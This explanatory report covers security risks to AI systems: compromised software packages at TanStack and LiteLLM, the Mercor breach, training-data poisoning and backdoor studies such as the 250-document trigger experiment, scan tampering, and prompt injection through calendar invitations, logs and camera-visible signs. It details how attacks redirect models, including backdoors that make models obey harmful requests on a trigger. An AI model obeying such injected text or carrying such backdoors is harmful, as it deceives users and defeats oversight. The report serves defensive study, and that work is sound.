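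After an earlier incident with Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that reject very recent releases, along with software that checks where new packages come from. It was doing this in stages and had not yet updated the two employees' devices. OpenAI says the new settings would have stopped those devices from downloading the malicious package.

OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or had altered its software. It also said that customers' passwords and keys were not affected. The company published these findings itself two days after the attack, although it had hired an outside forensics firm. They include no evidence that the attackers reached a model's weights or training data.

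Grafana Labs, another victim, makes monitoring software. In May it believed it had replaced every stolen credential, but its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that it had missed one. Sixty hours after the malware first ran, someone used that credential to change code, and soon began copying all of the company's repositories. Grafana Labs refused to pay a ransom. It found no intrusion into customers' production systems, and the security company Mandiant found no tampering with the software Grafana Labs delivers to users.

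### Why the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance

npm can show provenance for a package, in the form of a signed statement that names the code repository and the pipeline that built it. The malicious TanStack packages had such statements, and the statements were true, because the packages did come out of TanStack's own pipeline. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explains how the attackers managed this:

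1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check ran their code with the privileges of TanStack's own repository.
2. Their code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that several of TanStack's automated jobs share to save time.
3. TanStack's release job later loaded those files. The malicious code inside them took the short-lived token that identified the job, and used it to publish and sign the packages.

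The attackers didn't steal a long-lived npm password or key. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* adds that they left the publishing instructions unchanged, so reviewing them would have revealed nothing wrong. Provenance, like the signature on a sensor reading, identifies the source but doesn't show that the source was uncompromised.

At level 2 of the SLSA standard, a hosted service builds the software and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or read the signing key. Several reports credited the TanStack packages with level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. It also argues that a true level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the level 3 rules do forbid this kind of cache poisoning.

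Level 3 would not have fixed the unsafe automatic check the attackers used to get in. It also currently requires developers on GitHub to use a shared build procedure, so they have to trust whoever controls that procedure not to misuse it.

Provenance records work much better against an attacker outside the pipeline. In March the attackers used stolen credentials to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. If LiteLLM's releases had normally carried provenance records, their absence from those versions would have been a warning. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones and provides provenance records.

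A simple alert for packages published during a failed release might have caught the TanStack attack within minutes. Both release jobs failed because TanStack's own tests found a problem, but by then the malicious code had published the packages. SLSA also suggests that independent parties build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. The comparison is conclusive only if building the same code twice gives identical files, which isn't true of all software.

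### The key that LiteLLM never revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after March, with separate environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026, that pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub.

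In its first updates, LiteLLM said the attacker then used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the release pipeline and start the release, another to approve it and a third to delete records. LiteLLM later warned that parts of these updates were inaccurate or incomplete, and it had at first suspected that the attacker got in through a software flaw. If the detail about the accounts is right, requiring a second person's approval failed because the attacker could use that person's account too.

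The malicious version was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security, and as a ready-to-run container image for about two and a half hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Socket, another security company, estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, which would be about 237,000 in 1 hour and 44 minutes. Based on these figures, only about a fifth of installations would have taken the newest version, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have locked their installations to a specific version by then, but the estimates come from different companies and may not be comparable.

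About four and a half hours after the theft began, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could access. Wiz connects this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at a victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the release.

Checking LiteLLM's signature would not have exposed the malicious version, because the company's own pipeline had signed it. However, Help Net Security reports that the container image's build record listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the name with the expected one could have rejected the image, though a person could easily overlook the extra hyphen.

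The October attack has the same basic cause as Trivy's second compromise and the theft at Grafana Labs. Each company knew about a leak but left at least one exposed credential working. Removing a file from public view doesn't delete copies others have already made, so LiteLLM needed to revoke the key even if it saw no sign that anyone had used it.

### Who wants AI credentials, models and research

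Google's threat intelligence group described the people behind such thefts in a report of 8 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary (2026), they include TeamPCP, a financially motivated gang that Google calls UNC6780. The gang collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Its malware can take tokens from the memory of build machines, as in the TanStack attack, and hide files in the folders that AI coding assistants use.

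Google observed a Chinese state espionage group, UNC6508, seeking unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Extortionists have also stolen models, prompts, source code and research and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. Their victims included technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe, so companies that don't build leading models can also be targets.

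This is evidence of demand for stolen models, but Infosecurity Magazine doesn't connect the model thefts to malicious packages. The thieves who attacked LiteLLM and TanStack mainly wanted credentials. They can sell a stolen key to a hosted model immediately, because another criminal can use it the same day. Someone who wanted to poison training data would need to find the right storage account among thousands of stolen credentials, then stay unnoticed until the next training run. The same malware could give an attacker the access to do this, although none of the victims' reports mentions poisoned training data.

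Google also thinks AI assistants have made the problem worse, because developers who write software faster probably check the packages they install less carefully.

### What fixed versions, waiting periods and isolated steps would have stopped

OpenAI and LiteLLM name defences that protect against different parts of these attacks. The table gives each defence's likely effect, based on what the companies and investigators have published.

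| Defence | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users fix their versions | Protects anyone who didn't update that day | Same | Same |
| Users wait three days | Protects, since PyPI acted within three hours | Protects, according to OpenAI | Protects, since the release was gone within two hours |
| Publisher isolates build steps | Helps if Trivy ran in the pipeline | Helps only if the caches are separate too | Little effect, since the attacker controlled the code repositories |
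| Publisher uses short-lived credentials | Leaves no permanent publishing token to steal | Fails, because the malware used the token at once | Little effect, for the same reason as isolation |

Pinning a package to one version protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March. However, a version number or label alone may not be enough, as the moved labels in the Trivy attack showed. A good lock file, which lists the exact packages an application may install, also records a checksum for each, a short code calculated from the package's contents. The installer refuses any package whose checksum doesn't match. But pinned software gets no security fixes until someone updates it, and that update can still install a malicious release.

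Isolating the steps of the pipeline keeps a scanner from reaching the credentials for publishing. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments. This is worth doing whichever account of the March attack is correct, since a scanning job doesn't need 230 secrets. But if the malicious Trivy ran on a developer's laptop, as Boost Security thinks possible, isolation would not have protected the credentials on that laptop.

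A waiting period before installing new releases is easy to adopt. PyPI uses three days as its example, but even one day would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks and the Telnyx attack, where the malware stayed up longest. Waiting relies on somebody else finding the malware first. If every user waited, discovery would depend on the researchers who scan new releases, and they might need longer to find malware that doesn't crash anyone's computer. This is a reason to wait somewhat longer than a day.

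Waiting also delays urgent fixes. Suppose a company receives ten updates a year that repair flaws attackers are already exploiting. A three-day wait would leave it open to known attacks for an extra 30 days a year, and a one-day wait for an extra ten. For an internet-facing server, that exposure could easily be worse than the small chance of installing a malicious release.

The usual solution is to exempt security fixes from the waiting period. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, do this by default, and that developers can override the waiting period by hand. The exemption should depend on a vulnerability report from someone other than the package's publisher. If a line in the release notes were enough, an attacker with a stolen publishing token could call the malware a security fix and get it installed immediately.

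## Training data held or supplied by others

The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 also reached Mercor, which supplies training data to several competing AI labs. An intruder at such a supplier can learn how its customers train their models, and might be able to change what those models learn, without entering any customer's network.

### Who holds the data besides the developer

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text and images from public websites, whose owners can change or delete a page at any time. For later stages of training, the developers pay people to write difficult questions, answer them and grade the model's replies. A labelling company usually recruits these people, many of whom work at home on their own computers. Copies of the same material may then be stored by the developer, by the labelling company and on a contractor's laptop.

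Records of people using a product are another source of training data. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. Each reviewer needs an account that can open the chats, and an attacker could steal its login.

Altering training data can change how a model behaves, while stealing it leaves the model the same. Suppose a laboratory pays doctors to write 5,000 medical cases, each with a rubric listing the points that earn or lose marks. Training then rewards the model for answers with high marks. A thief who copies the rubrics learns what the laboratory counts as a good answer and which skills it is trying to improve. An intruder who can edit the rubrics could delete the mark for warning about a dangerous combination of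 drugs, and training would no longer reward that warning.

An attacker can copy training data at any time, but one who wants to alter it has to do so before training and get the change past anyone who reviews the data. The victim can recover from an alteration by restoring an older copy and retraining, but has no similar way to reverse a theft.

### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

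Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature, and AI companies use their work to improve models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names Google as another.

At the start of April, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensics experts were investigating. According to Mint, Mercor's spokeswoman did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' and contractors' data. In a 25 June update, Mercor (2026) said the investigation was complete and again traced the incident to the malicious LiteLLM versions.

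The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed much more, saying it had taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the group had some of Mercor's data, but not how much.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the four terabytes down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' own claims. In July, however, Mercor said its internal investigation had found "very limited" impacts on customer and contractor data, according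 to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Three terabytes of interviews and identity documents would be hard to describe that way. Both sides had a motive to misrepresent the scale of the breach, since Lapsus$ wanted to sell the data and Mercor wanted to keep its customers.

It is also uncertain how Lapsus$ got the data. Nolan cites researchers at Wiz who believed that TeamPCP, the gang behind the LiteLLM attack, had begun working with Lapsus$. TeamPCP could plausibly have passed on credentials stolen from Mercor, but Mercor confirmed only the LiteLLM attack and did not answer Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims.

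Contractors soon sued Mercor. A complaint filed in California on 1 April alleges that poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The suits allege that the breach exposed job interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative.

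The most valuable material for the AI laboratories would be their instructions to Mercor. The Next Web, following reporting by Wired, says that data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies may have leaked. Mercor works for several competing laboratories, so one intruder could learn the methods of all of them. Nobody has publicly confirmed which instructions, if any, the thieves took.

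The customers' public statements, the press accounts and the reported lawsuits don't mention altered training data either. They all describe theft and exposure, which fits an extortion group's methods, since it can demand money to keep stolen files private. But a stolen database login often lets an attacker change data as well as read it. A careful customer would therefore compare data received after the break-in with earlier copies, and have specialists recheck a sample of anything new.

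### How Mercor's customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to *The Wall Street Journal* and said the company was investigating. The pause was still in force in July. OpenAI investigated the breach but did not pause its projects. Anthropic's first response is less clear. The summary of The Next Web's article mentions an investigation at Anthropic, but the article itself says the company had not publicly commented on its exposure. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still Mercor customers in July.

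These decisions are poor evidence of how much each laboratory lost. Meta may have had more at stake, or it may have found it easier to do without Mercor because it had invested in Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors.

Mercor's business has grown quickly since. Its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, double the figure four months earlier, although contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what customers pay. On 10 November 2026 it announced $750 million in funding at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) lists the chip maker Nvidia among the investors.

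Mercor plans to use its $750M in new funding to sell to businesses in every industry. According to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), the company builds each customer a private test that measures AI models against the customer's own standards, then trains models to meet those standards. To do this, Mercor has to learn how the customer works, including its internal policies and unusual cases. A second breach could therefore expose internal information from many companies that have never built an AI model.

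### How stolen information may have led outsiders to a restricted model

Information taken from Mercor may also have helped people use one of Anthropic's models without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it because it can find and exploit software flaws. On the same day, a handful of people in a private Discord chat started using it.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of the people who gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was on the network, based partly on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence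 that its core systems were affected.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the route ran from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor, and finally to a model that Mercor didn't host. The contractor's access probably mattered more than knowing the model's address, which is little use without a way past the login. Using a hosted model is much less serious than copying its weights. Still, the case shows why a laboratory should change any naming scheme or internal address that a supplier may have leaked, even if no password leaked with it.

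### Photographs from test vacuum cleaners

A labelling contractor can expose private data without any hacking. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2022), Guo traced 15 images from inside people's homes. Test versions of an iRobot robot vacuum had recorded them in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child's face.

The robots needed to recognise furniture, pets and other obstacles. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, which paid people around the world to draw boxes around the objects and name them. Workers in Venezuela posted some of the images in private groups on Facebook and other sites, where they discussed their work.

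iRobot said that the images came from modified development robots and not from models on sale. The people who had them at home were employees or paid volunteers who had agreed to send video to the company for training. Some testers later told Guo that they felt misled, because they had not understood that people in other countries would look at the recordings. iRobot said it would end its relationship with the service provider responsible for the leak.

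Workers have to see a picture to label it, so encrypting the images on their way to Scale AI would not have prevented this. A developer can remove faces before sending pictures out, discard those taken in bathrooms, or have workers label them on locked-down computers. Someone could still photograph a screen under any of these measures, but the first two reduce what can leak.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

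Meta exposed training data inside its own company. In April 2026 it introduced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and other computer activity to train AI models. Most employees had to take part.

In June, sensitive data from Meta's AI training programme became accessible across the company. The data included private conversations, information about job performance and transcriptions, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026), which relied on screenshots reviewed by Business Insider. Meta classified the incident as SEV 2, two levels below the most severe, SEV 0, and paused the programme while it investigated.

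The exposure was internal rather than the result of an attack, and Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. But such a store would be useful to an intruder, because a record of everything an engineer types can include passwords, unreleased code and private messages. An attacker who hijacked one employee's account would normally see only what that employee could open. While the store was accessible to the whole company, that account could also have opened recordings of many other employees.

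### Datasets that consist of web addresses

Some of the largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption, and developers download the pictures themselves. This keeps the list small and means its publisher doesn't have to distribute other people's photographs. But the owner of an address can change the picture there after the publisher has checked it.

An attacker can take control of a website's addresses without breaking into the site. People rent domain names, usually by the year, and when an owner stops paying, someone else can register the name and control every address under it. Suppose a lapsed hobby site once hosted 1,000 photographs of stop signs. An attacker who registers the domain can put any pictures at those addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will pair them with captions about stop signs. Developers who downloaded it earlier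 still have the real photographs. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different data at the same address.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains in 2022 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

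Carlini and Terzis had already shown in 2021 that altering 0.01% of a dataset can be enough to plant a backdoor. They did this to a model that learns to match pictures with text, by putting a small patch on 300 of three million training images and changing their captions. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can't change the captions, because they stay in the published list. They would need to buy domains whose captions already name the desired object, then replace the pictures with others that carry the patch.

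Wikipedia allows a different version of the attack. Its volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but many developers train on snapshots, which are complete copies made at regular intervals. An attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can edit it just before then. The false text stays in the snapshot even after volunteers repair the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else prevented it. Making the copying order unpredictable, or copying only edits that have survived for a few days, would remove most of the attacker's advantage.

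These figures measure the opportunity for attack, and the researchers did not report finding anyone who had carried out either attack on a working model. They warned the datasets' maintainers and suggested defences.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of text poisoning against language models depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share. That made poisoning the largest models seem impractical, because the attacker would have to write more text as datasets grew.

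Souly, Rando and colleagues describe the experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used proportionally more text for larger models, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers chose this effect because it is harmless and easy to measure.

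With 100 poisoned documents the attack was unreliable, but with 250 it worked at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text, or roughly 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the text would have to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

One person could write 250 web pages in a few days. Getting them into a training set is harder, because developers choose their sources and remove text that looks like nonsense. But if a filter caught 90% of the poisoned pages, the attacker could publish 2,500 to get 250 through, which is still not an enormous number. Filters work better when they detect the whole pattern, because then publishing more copies doesn't help.

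The experiment also has important limits. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The main tests measured the backdoor before the further training that companies do before release to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A model that prints gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, unless the attacker wants to disable a service that can't avoid the trigger.

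### Does the result extend to worse behaviour?

Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. They trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Again, the attack's success depended mostly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data changed greatly.

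Tan, Huang and Li found a similar pattern soon afterwards in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025). Each of their poisoned examples paired a prompt ending in a trigger word with the reply "Sure". None contained a harmful answer, so a reviewer who looked only for dangerous text would have found nothing to remove. After fine-tuning, some models also answered harmful requests that ended with the trigger, while others replied only "Sure". A few dozen poisoned examples were enough to cause this in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one to eight billion parameters.

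Both results concern fine-tuning, the stage for which companies like Mercor supply data. An attacker who could edit a few dozen of a supplier's examples would be much better placed than one who published pages on the open web and hoped a developer would collect them. But the datasets are also small enough for people to check, and "Sure" as a complete answer to a serious question looks odd to anyone who reads it.

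Harmful backdoors seem harder to plant in the first, much longer stage of training. In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text used at that stage and then trained the models to be helpful and harmless. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects after this training, making the models produce gibberish, reveal private prompts, or favour a product or a false claim. The fourth, meant to make the models obey harmful requests, did not persist.

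It is still unclear whether a few hundred web pages could make a leading model behave dangerously after all its safety training. The attack in the 2024 study failed, which is a reason to doubt that they could, but an attacker with better examples might succeed.

### What a checksum can and can't detect

The simplest defence against a changed web page is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, like those that lock files use for software packages. The dataset's publisher lists a checksum beside each picture's address, and developers discard any downloaded picture whose checksum differs. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different checksum. If the checksum is calculated with a modern cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different picture with the same checksum.

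This check stops someone who buys a domain after the publisher has calculated the codes. It also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Suppose 5% of the 400 million pictures in a dataset have changed this way. The developer would lose 20 million good pictures to remove 40,000 poisoned ones, a ratio of 500 to 1. Some developers might accept that, since they would still have about 380 million pictures. Others might skip the check to keep the data, which would leave the poisoned pictures in.

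Checksums can't detect tampering that happened before they were computed. If an attacker poisoned a web page before the publisher visited it, the checksum is computed from the poisoned page, and every later download of that page will match. A Wikipedia snapshot containing the false sentence also gets a valid checksum, as does a rubric that someone altered at a labelling company before delivery. Similarly, a reading from a hijacked sensor can carry a valid signature and still be false.

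A checksum is also useless if the attacker can replace it along with the data. An intruder who controls the publisher's server can upload a poisoned dataset and a new list of checksums. The publisher can guard against this by signing the list with a key stored on another machine, or developers can keep their own copy of the original list.

Someone has to judge the content to catch a bad first copy. A developer can compare the same fact on several unrelated websites, have two specialists answer the same question independently, or test whether a model improves when one supplier's data is left out. Baracaldo and colleagues tried the last method on sensors. It is practical for a small fine-tuned model but far too expensive for one that takes months to train.

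### What the NSA, CISA and their partners recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. This voluntary guidance covers three risks: data from outside suppliers, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which ordinary changes in the world make a model's training data outdated.

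The agencies recommend getting data from reliable sources and keeping records of its provenance. They also recommend using checksums to protect data in storage and in transit, and signing every authorised revision. Their other recommendations are encryption, access controls matched to the sensitivity of the data, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

The guidance discusses both of the attacks on web datasets that Carlini and colleagues described. It advises publishers to attach cryptographic hashes to the material they link to, and users to check the data for malicious or inaccurate content before they take it in. Only the second step deals with data that was already bad when it was first copied. That step is also harder to carry out, since nobody can read billions of pages and the guidance can't supply a test that detects every kind of poisoning.

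Signed revisions would help a laboratory detect tampering if its supplier were hacked. If each medical case carried the signature of the doctor who wrote it, the signature would no longer be valid after an intruder edited the case in the supplier's database. The doctor's key would have to be stored where the intruder couldn't reach it, such as on a hardware device on the doctor's desk. If the key were stored beside the database, the intruder could use it to sign the altered case.

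The advice on access and deletion is more useful against theft than methods that detect changes. A labelling company doesn't need to keep a customer's rubrics on a connected server after the project ends, and it may not need to keep every recorded job interview. It can also store each customer's work under separate credentials, so that a stolen login opens only that customer's files.

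## Devices that feed or store a model in use

An attacker who controls a device that supplies a model's input can falsify that input without touching the model's weights, even if the model was trained on clean data. A single wrong answer can do serious harm, and in a system that keeps learning, such as the air-quality forecaster, false readings can also alter later training. Some devices also store the model, and their owner or an intruder may be able to copy it.

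### Medical scans altered inside a hospital

A CT scanner's workstation sends each scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, over the hospital's internal network to a central server, where radiologists open it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker on this network could add signs of lung cancer to a scan or remove them. They tested separately whether scans could be intercepted and whether altered scans would deceive.

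The researchers carried out the interception at a hospital that had given them permission to break in. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the network. When they scanned a medical dummy, the small computer captured the scan. The hospital's systems had sent it twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted it but left the contents readable.

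The researchers used public lung scans to train two neural networks, one to fill a blanked-out cube of a scan with cancer and the other to fill it with healthy-looking tissue. Both took the surrounding anatomy into account. This mattered because when the researchers simply pasted tumours into ten scans, a radiologist recognised all ten as fake (and wrongly rejected three genuine ones).

Three radiologists then examined 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. The researchers had added fake cancers to 30 scans and removed real cancers from another 30. Screening software that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 examined the same scans.

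| | Deceived by added cancer | Deceived by removed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists, unaware of the attack | 89 of 90 diagnoses | 81 of 90 diagnoses |
| Screening software | 30 of 30 scans | 26 of 30 scans |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives higher figures for removals, 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the software.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives 70% and 90%. Only five scans had added cancers and five had removed ones, so each percentage is based on about 15 judgements. The radiologists also mistook some real cancers for fakes, so a warning alone would be a poor defence.

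A more accurate detector wouldn't necessarily do better than the 2017 software, because it is meant to report anything that looks like a tumour, and the added tumours looked real. So the hospital has to protect the scan before the software reads it.

### What encryption and signatures would have changed

Working encryption between the workstation and the server would have stopped the small computer from reading the scans or altering them unnoticed. But the server and the radiologist's computer have to decrypt a scan to use it, so an intruder on either machine could still change it.

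If the scanner signs each scan and the radiologist's viewing program checks the signature, the check also reveals changes made on those machines. An attacker who controls the scanner can still make it sign a false image, as with a hijacked sensor.

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allowed for digital signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital system use them. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its customers didn't encrypt internal traffic because doing so was "not common practice". Some hospitals also had old equipment that couldn't encrypt data.

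Researchers have since studied attacks that use text instead of altered anatomy. In 2025 Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues published a study of prompt injection against models that interpret images in cancer medicine. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines the same kind of attack on models that write compliance documents.

### Why a language model may obey its data

A conventional program keeps data apart from commands. The city's storage, for example, stores each sensor reading as a number and will never run it as a program, however strange the number is. A language model, however, receives instructions and data together as one long sequence of words and word fragments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that many applications mix the developer's instructions with outside text and cannot reliably preserve the boundary between them.

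A developer can put labels around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the labels are also text, so an attacker can fake the one that marks the end of the data. Training can make a model better at ignoring such tricks, but it doesn't guarantee that the model always will.

Any text field that an outsider can fill may carry an instruction. A visitor's phone could join the office WiFi under a name that contains one, and an assistant that lists the connected devices would read it. An outsider could also put an instruction in a user name that a failed login leaves in a log, on a printed sign that a camera photographs, or in the title of an invitation that appears in someone's calendar.

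### "Invitation Is All You Need"

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to make Google's assistant Gemini operate devices in a home. Gemini had a central model that planned each task and called on separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with an instruction in its title. This required only the victim's email address.
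2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent passed the title to the central model along with the other events.
4. When the victim later said something like "thanks", the central model called on the home agent, which opened the windows, turned on the lights or started the boiler.

Google had tried to prevent this kind of spread by letting only the central model start agents and by keeping each agent's working context private. But the central model had to read the calendar agent's answer, so it received the instruction and could start the home agent. Delaying the action until the victim said "thanks" helped the attack get around Google's rule.

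The researchers' other attacks through invitations and emails included deleting appointments, sending out email subject lines and streaming video of the user through Zoom. They ran every experiment on their own accounts. Users can set their calendars to keep out invitations from unknown senders, but one from a former partner or a colleague might still get through.

Nassi and colleagues classified 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, although their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. They estimated, without testing it, that a combination of defences would bring every threat down to medium risk or lower. Their method averages six scores from 0 to 3. With the defences in place, the scores for an attack that opens the windows are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17. An attack stops counting as "unlikely" at 1.2, so one more point would raise the risk from medium back to high.

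### Google's response and a second attack

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working. It then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that looks for malicious instructions. Google says these defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations.

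A follow-up attack soon got past them by hiding instructions in notifications from WhatsApp, Slack and text messages. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, explains that Gemini processed some of the text without reading it aloud, such as words inside a link, so a driver listening to messages wouldn't notice anything. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 and that Google fixed the problem in mid-November by improving its classifier.

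Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

### Logs that an intruder helps to write

Security teams use language models to read logs, and intruders write part of those logs when they attack. For example, a web server may record the address an intruder requests, so the request can carry both the attack and an instruction for the model to ignore the attack.

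*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with invented logs and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four kinds of text were added to records of attacks. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions almost never worked, and text made to look encoded never did. False claims of authority, such as a note from a supposed security administrator, worked much better. So did text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict of "benign". The table shows how often the most effective of the four succeeded.

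| Model's task | No defence | Labels around the data | Labels and a word filter | Labels and a fixed choice of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise an incident | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

According to the paper's summary, its strongest defence, the fixed choice of answers, cut average attack success from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked and that a sensible attacker would avoid. Against the most effective text, the word filter did about as well as the fixed answers or better. Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, and a newer one might resist these attacks better.

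Their model could only advise an analyst, but *LogJack* (2026) examined agents that can also run commands to repair cloud systems. It tested eight models with 42 malicious log entries, and also tested filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source filter. The formatting of the logs defeated every filter that inspected the model's input.

### Signs in front of a camera

An attacker can give a model instructions through a camera without hacking the camera. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), attacks using text placed in a camera's view succeeded more than 80% of the time across the tested models, which could choose actions such as stopping or turning left. The attack still worked at night and with blurred images, but became less effective with distance because the letters looked smaller.

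*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models on images of the kind a wearable camera might record, including exit signs and stairs. The models struggled to distinguish text in the surroundings from what the user wanted. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) added the text of a sign directly to the robot's list of observations instead of using a camera. This could show how the language model reacts to the text, but not whether a real robot would have read the sign.

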